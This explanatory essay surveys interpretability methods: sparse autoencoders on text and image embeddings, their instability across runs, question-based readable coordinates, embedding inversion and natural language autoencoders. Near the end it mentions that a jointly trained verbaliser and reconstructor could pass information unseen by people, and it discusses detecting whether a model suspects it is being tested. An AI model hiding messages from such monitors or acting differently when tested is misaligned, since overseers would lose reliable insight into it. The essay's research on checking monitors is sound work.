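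|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term measures the copying error. The second grows with every active entry, so most entries stay at zero.

Suppose a passage about the cost of a telescope has the embedding (0.9, 0.7), and the decoder has four directions: (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6). The encoder takes the dot product with each direction and subtracts 0.05, which gives 0.85, 0.65, −0.07 and −1.19. Negative results are set to zero, so f is (0.85, 0.65, 0, 0). With b at zero, the decoder returns (0.85, 0.65), which is 0.05 too low in each coordinate. If λ is 0.1, the loss is 0.005 + 0.15 = 0.155. A perfect copy would have a loss of 0.16, so training pushes the values slightly too low. Many recent versions avoid this by keeping only the k largest entries and dropping the penalty, a design called top-k.

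This procedure uses no predefined concepts, such as telescopes or money. As with the sparse word vectors of the 2010s, each entry gets its label afterwards, based on the passages where its value is highest. Language models now usually write and test these labels.

### Abstracts, chat logs and photographs

O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the top-k design to OpenAI text embeddings of 272,000 astrophysics abstracts and 153,000 computer science abstracts. Their smallest autoencoder rewrote the 1,536 coordinates as 3,072 entries, of which 16 could be active at once. GPT-4o labelled each entry using the five abstracts with the highest values and some on which the entry was inactive. A smaller model then used the label to predict whether the entry would be active for six other abstracts. The median correlation between its predictions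 and the truth was 0.85 to 0.98 for astrophysics and 0.65 to 0.71 for computer science. The inactive abstracts were random, which makes the test fairly easy.

O'Neill and colleagues also tested whether changing the entries could steer a search. For each query, they set one active entry to zero and raised another that had been inactive. A language model then compared the papers found before and after the edit and picked, from five options, the subject that had become more or less prominent. They compared these edits with queries that another model had rewritten in words. When the edited query had a cosine of 0.75 with the original, the first model was about 20% more accurate for the autoencoder's edits than for the rewritten queries. The directions therefore affect a search roughly as their labels suggest, but the test used only entries whose labels had already scored almost perfectly on the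 prediction test.

The copies are imperfect, and larger autoencoders improve them slowly. The error fell in proportion to n^(−0.12) to n^(−0.18), where n is the number of entries, so doubling n reduces the error by only 8% to 12%. O'Neill and colleagues didn't test the copies on standard benchmarks, so the loss in search quality is unknown.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, built document vectors without a text embedding model. They ran each document through Llama 3.3 70B, applied an existing autoencoder to the internal vector at every token, and kept each entry's highest value across the document. Each resulting vector had 65,536 entries, of which 61,521 had labels.

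This list can pick out properties that ordinary embeddings tend to miss. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", a search with ordinary embeddings returned a text about repetitive loops, while a search with the autoencoder returned one that kept repeating itself. In a comparison of Grok-4 with nine other models, the entries suggested that Grok-4 clarifies ambiguous questions more often, and a language model that checked the answers found a difference of 20 percentage points. Finding such differences with language models alone cost two to eight times as much.

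Jiang and colleagues also examined 10,000 training examples for the language model Tulu 3. Entries for mathematics and lists in the prompts tended to occur with an entry for "hope" in the answers, because many answers to mathematical problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". The researchers then tested Tulu 3 on new prompts and found that it had learned to use the phrase, sometimes even for programming questions, especially those with several parts and a character. A wrong label would have done little harm, because the researchers read the texts and ran an experiment before drawing a conclusion.

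Jiang and colleagues say that the method needs more computation than ordinary embeddings and is not optimised for measuring overall similarity. Searches worked best on text similar to the chat logs used to train the autoencoder.

*Playing with Vision Embeddings*, an online essay, applies the same idea to DINOv3, a model that turns an image into 384 numbers. The autoencoder rewrites these as 12,288 entries, with at most 32 active per image. For a photograph of a path through redwoods, the essay shows 13 active entries, with values from 0.001 to 0.237, which appear to represent trees, greenery, fences and paths. Because DINOv3 does not use language, the essay illustrates each entry with a picture, made by adjusting an image until its embedding points along the entry's direction.

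Two of these pictures, each for one of the 12,288 entries, showed strawberries. The author tested how the two entries differed by giving DINOv3 strawberries in different sizes and numbers, and then a sliced one. The first entry was strongest for a single large fruit, and the second for small or numerous ones. For one large whole strawberry, the first entry's value was 0.51 and the second's was 0.22. For a sliced one, the values were 0.07 and 0.16, so the first entry hardly responds to a cut strawberry. The label "strawberry" would have seemed right for both entries.

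The results of combining entries are also less predictable than their labels suggest. Adding the directions for corn kernels and a triumphal arch produced an arch made of corn, but adding those for corn and screws produced screws lying on top of corn.

### Different runs and different sizes

If an autoencoder uncovers features that the model really has, training it again should uncover the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random initial weights. They counted an entry as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched those of the same entry in the other autoencoder, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The autoencoders shared 42% of their 32,768 entries for a small language model, but only 30% of 131,000 for Llama 3 8B. Many of the unshared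 entries had good labels, so a single run evidently misses readable features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder divides up the space in a useful way rather than giving a complete list of the features the model uses.

The best reply is that the entries that change between runs matter less. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2. On average, an entry reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, though most entries reappeared either nearly always or almost never. Removing unstable entries did far less damage to the copies and to GPT-2's predictions than removing stable ones, even though only a quarter as many stable entries were removed. The unstable entries also tended to have more superficial labels. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for stable entries.

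Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable directions from different runs occupy much the same region of the space. Different runs may therefore produce different axes for the same region, much as two people can draw different perpendicular axes on the same sheet of paper. However, the region's effective dimension is about 60% of the full space's dimension, so the overlap doesn't much narrow down where any single direction will be.

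Some of the disagreement comes from using too little data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders with a reference version trained on 500 million tokens. In one configuration, 2% of the entries closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. Yet the copies were nearly as good as the reference's with much less data, so an autoencoder can copy vectors accurately before its entries have settled.

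The number of entries also affects what each one represents. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. An autoencoder with six entries could use one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square would activate two. With nine entries, it could use one for each combination, so a blue square would activate one. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length 1, the penalty on activity is 2 for the separate entries and √2, or about 1.41, for the combined one. The penalty therefore favours combinations, although colour and shape are the simpler properties.

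In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) use this example to explain what they found in real models. They trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the first, and it broke an "Einstein" entry into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Larger autoencoders did combine old features, but adding some of their entries to a smaller autoencoder improved its copies, so those entries must have captured information that the smaller one had missed. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

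### Readable entries from random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested whether readable entries show what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of Pythia language models with random numbers and trained autoencoders on the models' internal vectors. In many settings, a language model's labels for the resulting entries predicted when each entry would be active about as well as its labels for the trained networks did.

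Random networks can produce entries that people can label because the text has patterns. Even with random weights, the word "dog" starts with the same vector each time it appears, so an autoencoder can give it an entry. When Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, the labels predicted activity little better than chance. Entries from random networks also tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every layer, while entries from trained networks responded to more varied tokens in later layers. A high score therefore shows that an entry follows a describable pattern in the text. That may be enough for sorting documents, as Jiang and colleagues do, but not for explaining what a model has learned.

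Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. One version had fixed random decoder directions, another had a fixed random encoder, and a third let each direction move only a limited distance from its random start. The results were close to those of fully trained autoencoders:

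| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality of the copy | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well labels predict activity | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding a given concept in a few entries | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The third version is less random than it sounds. Its directions had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting positions, but a direction of length 1 can do this and still have a component of length 0.6 at right angles to its start. Training can set the direction of that component, so the whole direction can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any feature. Unrelated directions in a space of this size typically have a cosine of about 0.02. This version lost only about 6% in copying quality, but it had plenty of room to learn. This objection doesn't apply to the versions with completely fixed parts.

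Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial vectors from 3,200 known features in 100 coordinates, with about 20 features present at a time. When some features were much more common than others, four types of autoencoder each accounted for 71% of the variance. The top-k type recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common. When every feature was equally common, top-k recovered 99.9%, while a closely related type recovered three of the 3,200. This is somewhat reassuring about the work of O'Neill and colleagues, who used top-k, but real texts have many rare features.

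### Circles cut into pieces

Sparse autoencoders work best if each feature is a straight direction, but some properties vary continuously or run in cycles. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that Llama 3.1 8B's vectors for days of the week, temperatures and colours lie along curves or curved surfaces. When they moved the vectors gradually from "Wednesday" towards "Thursday", the model's predictions changed smoothly, so the curve reflects how the model behaves as well as how the vectors look when plotted.

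An autoencoder tends to cut such a curve into pieces. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) shows this with a circle and 4, 8 or 24 entries. Four directions, pointing right, up, left and down, can copy every point exactly, but most points need two active entries, whose values add up to 1.27 on average. With 24 evenly spaced directions, the autoencoder can represent each point with just the nearest one. The values then add up to about 1 on average, and the average squared error is 0.006. For any λ above about 0.02, the 24 directions give the lower loss. Someone who reads a single entry will then find a label for one short stretch of the circle and no sign of the circle itself.

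Bhalla and colleagues defend autoencoders, arguing that the curve is still there, spread over a group of entries. They look for such groups by checking which entries tend to be active together and which rarely are. They admit this is unreliable, because many entries respond to a mixture of things.

They also suggest that curves explain why runs differ, since there are several equally good ways to divide the same curve. But a simple circle can't account for Paulo and Belrose's result. Two sets of eight evenly spaced directions can always be paired so that partners are at most 22.5 degrees apart, a cosine of at least 0.92, so they would all count as shared under the 0.7 rule. The explanation requires surfaces with more dimensions, where two sets of directions have more room to differ.

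### Coordinates that answer questions

Another approach is to write the labels first. Oda and colleagues trace this work to Benara and colleagues (2024), who had a language model write yes-or-no questions for a task and used the answers as coordinates. Yiqun Sun and colleagues (2025) then clustered a large collection of texts and had a language model write questions that distinguish each cluster from the others.

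Oda and colleagues arranged such questions in four levels. They divided 6.8 million texts into 40 clusters, split each cluster into five, and repeated the split twice, which gave 4,996 clusters at the deepest level. For every cluster, GPT-4o mini wrote ten questions that should get a "yes" for texts inside it and a "no" for texts outside. Removing near-duplicates left 213, 861, 3,462 and 13,914 questions at the four levels.

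At the deepest level, a language model would have to answer 13,914 questions about every new text. To avoid this, they collected its answers for about 100 texts per question, or 1.4 million answers for that level, and trained a tiny network for each question to predict the answer from an ordinary text embedding. A new text then needs no calls to the language model, but its readable vector is predicted from an unreadable one, so a coordinate with a clear label can still have the wrong value.

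One of the published examples has a doubtful answer. For the search query "what level is blood pressure too low", the system answers "yes" when asked whether the article is likely to be used in academic settings or coursework. Oda and colleagues checked only a sample of the questions by hand and say a fuller human evaluation is needed.

The table compares these vectors with ordinary ones. Each score is a task's average over several datasets, and a perfect score is 100.

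| Method | Coordinates readable? | Sentence similarity | Clustering | Search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI embedding | No | 82.3 | 43.1 | 58.0 |
| AnglE embedding | No | 85.9 | 42.1 | 56.2 |
| GloVe, averaged over the text | No | 62.7 | 26.4 | 23.7 |
| Benara and colleagues' approach, with predicted answers | Yes | 65.2 | 29.0 | 17.2 |
| Yiqun Sun and colleagues, original result | Yes | 77.6 | 35.5 | 30.0 |
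| Oda and colleagues, 13,914 questions | Yes | 79.3 | 38.0 | 31.6 |
| Oda and colleagues, 3,462 questions | Yes | 78.8 | 36.9 | 27.3 |
| Oda and colleagues, 213 questions | Yes | 66.9 | 26.3 | 6.4 |
| BM25 keyword matching | Yes | – | – | 43.2 |

The best question-based vectors score within a few points of the OpenAI embedding on sentence similarity, but little more than half as much on search. On search they also score lower than BM25, a much older method that ranks documents by the words they share with the query, so anyone can explain its results word by word. The gap is largest on specialised collections. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, BM25 scores 68.7 and the vectors built from the 13,914 questions score 25.4, probably because a claim may depend on one particular protein or drug, which is unlikely to have its own question.

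Even when a vector is readable, an explanation based on it can be too long, because explaining why two texts are similar means listing every question that gets a "yes" for both. Oda and colleagues shorten this list by replacing specific questions with broader ones from a higher level, so that a question about species of flies becomes one about insects. They consider the third level the best compromise between performance and length. A broader question can describe the text less well, as in the blood pressure example, where a question about health or medical conditions becomes "Does the article discuss physical or anatomical concepts?"

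### Coordinates that compare with chosen texts

In a related method, which Oda and colleagues attribute to Wang and colleagues (2025), each coordinate is a text's similarity to a chosen "anchor" text:

vᵢ = similarity(text, anchor i)

If the similarity is a cosine between embeddings of length 1, each anchor is a named direction, and vᵢ is the text's position along it. If there are as many anchors as the embedding has coordinates, and no anchor is a weighted sum of the others, this is a change of axes, and the original embedding can be recovered exactly. The anchors still may not be the directions that matter most.

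These values are also harder to interpret than a yes or no. Suppose an anchor is a newspaper report of a football final, and another text has a similarity of 0.6 to it. The texts might share the sport, the excitement of a final or just the newspaper style. Oda and colleagues object that different people may interpret such vectors differently, since every coordinate has some value for every text.

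### Turning a vector back into text

Researchers can also try to recover the text from its embedding without interpreting the coordinates, as Jha and colleagues did with company emails. Success shows how much information the embedding retains, but not whether its coordinates mean anything.

Researchers can easily check a recovered text by embedding it with the same model and comparing the result with the original vector. Unrelated texts can also have high cosine similarity, so the best test is whether the recovered text comes closer to the original vector than other plausible texts on the same subject.

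A recovered text can pass this test and still differ from the original. *Playing with Vision Embeddings* shows four images generated from the embedding of each of three photographs. The images match the photograph's general scene, but they differ from one another and misplace or duplicate objects. Each embedding has only 384 numbers, so many different images have nearly the same one. A recovered text can likewise be wrong about a name or a number that barely affects the embedding.

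### Models that describe vectors

The vectors inside a language model combine information from the preceding text with whatever the model has computed so far, so even perfect recovery of the text wouldn't explain them. In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues presented the natural language autoencoder, which describes such a vector in English. It has the same structure as a sparse autoencoder, but with a written description in place of the long list. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains its two parts. The verbaliser is a language model that receives the vector z in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes a description. The reconstructor gets only the description and produces a vector ẑ. Training rewards the pair with

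−2(1 − cos(z, ẑ))

This is 0 when the two vectors point in the same direction and −0.4 when their cosine is 0.8.

Even a fluent description will therefore usually score poorly if it omits something that makes a large difference to the vector, because the reconstructor will miss the target. The titles of Clio's clusters are not tested this way. But the reconstructor is trained together with the network that writes the descriptions, unlike the embedding model that one would use to check a recovered text. The two networks might learn to pass information in ways that people don't notice, for example through the choice of words to quote.

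*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) measured how much of the source text the descriptions could quote. One version of the autoencoder received the vectors from 12 consecutive positions in a text, and its descriptions repeated an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from that text, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. The researchers also trained a reconstructor on the last 12 tokens alone. It explained 64% of the variance in the vectors, while the full system explained about 80%, so copying could account for up to four-fifths of the score. The researchers don't consider this a major problem at present, because the descriptions did about as well as the standard version's, or better, on most other tests.

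The way training begins is another reason for caution. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), both networks first learn from vectors paired with Claude's summaries of the text that came before each one. The verbaliser therefore starts out as a summariser. A summary of a passage about rivers can help the reconstructor get close to the right vector, because vectors from passages about rivers resemble one another, even if the summary reveals nothing about what the model was doing with the passage.

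Descriptions from Activation Oracles are checked differently. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication* (2026) describes an Activation Oracle as a single model that answers questions about a vector. It learns from questions with known answers, such as which tokens came just before or after, or what a hidden instruction to the model under study contained. Researchers can measure its accuracy on new questions of these kinds, but not on the questions people would most like to ask, such as whether that model suspects a trick, because nobody knows the answers.

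With a natural language autoencoder, one can at least test such a claim separately from the rest of the description. If a description reads "a question about rivers, which the model suspects is a trick", one can delete the second half and run the reconstructor again. If the new vector is just as close to the original, the score provides no support for the claim about a trick. If it is further away, the difference between the two reconstructions is a candidate direction for suspicion. If that direction does represent suspicion, adding it to the model's own vector should make the model's answer more wary, and subtracting it should make the answer less wary.
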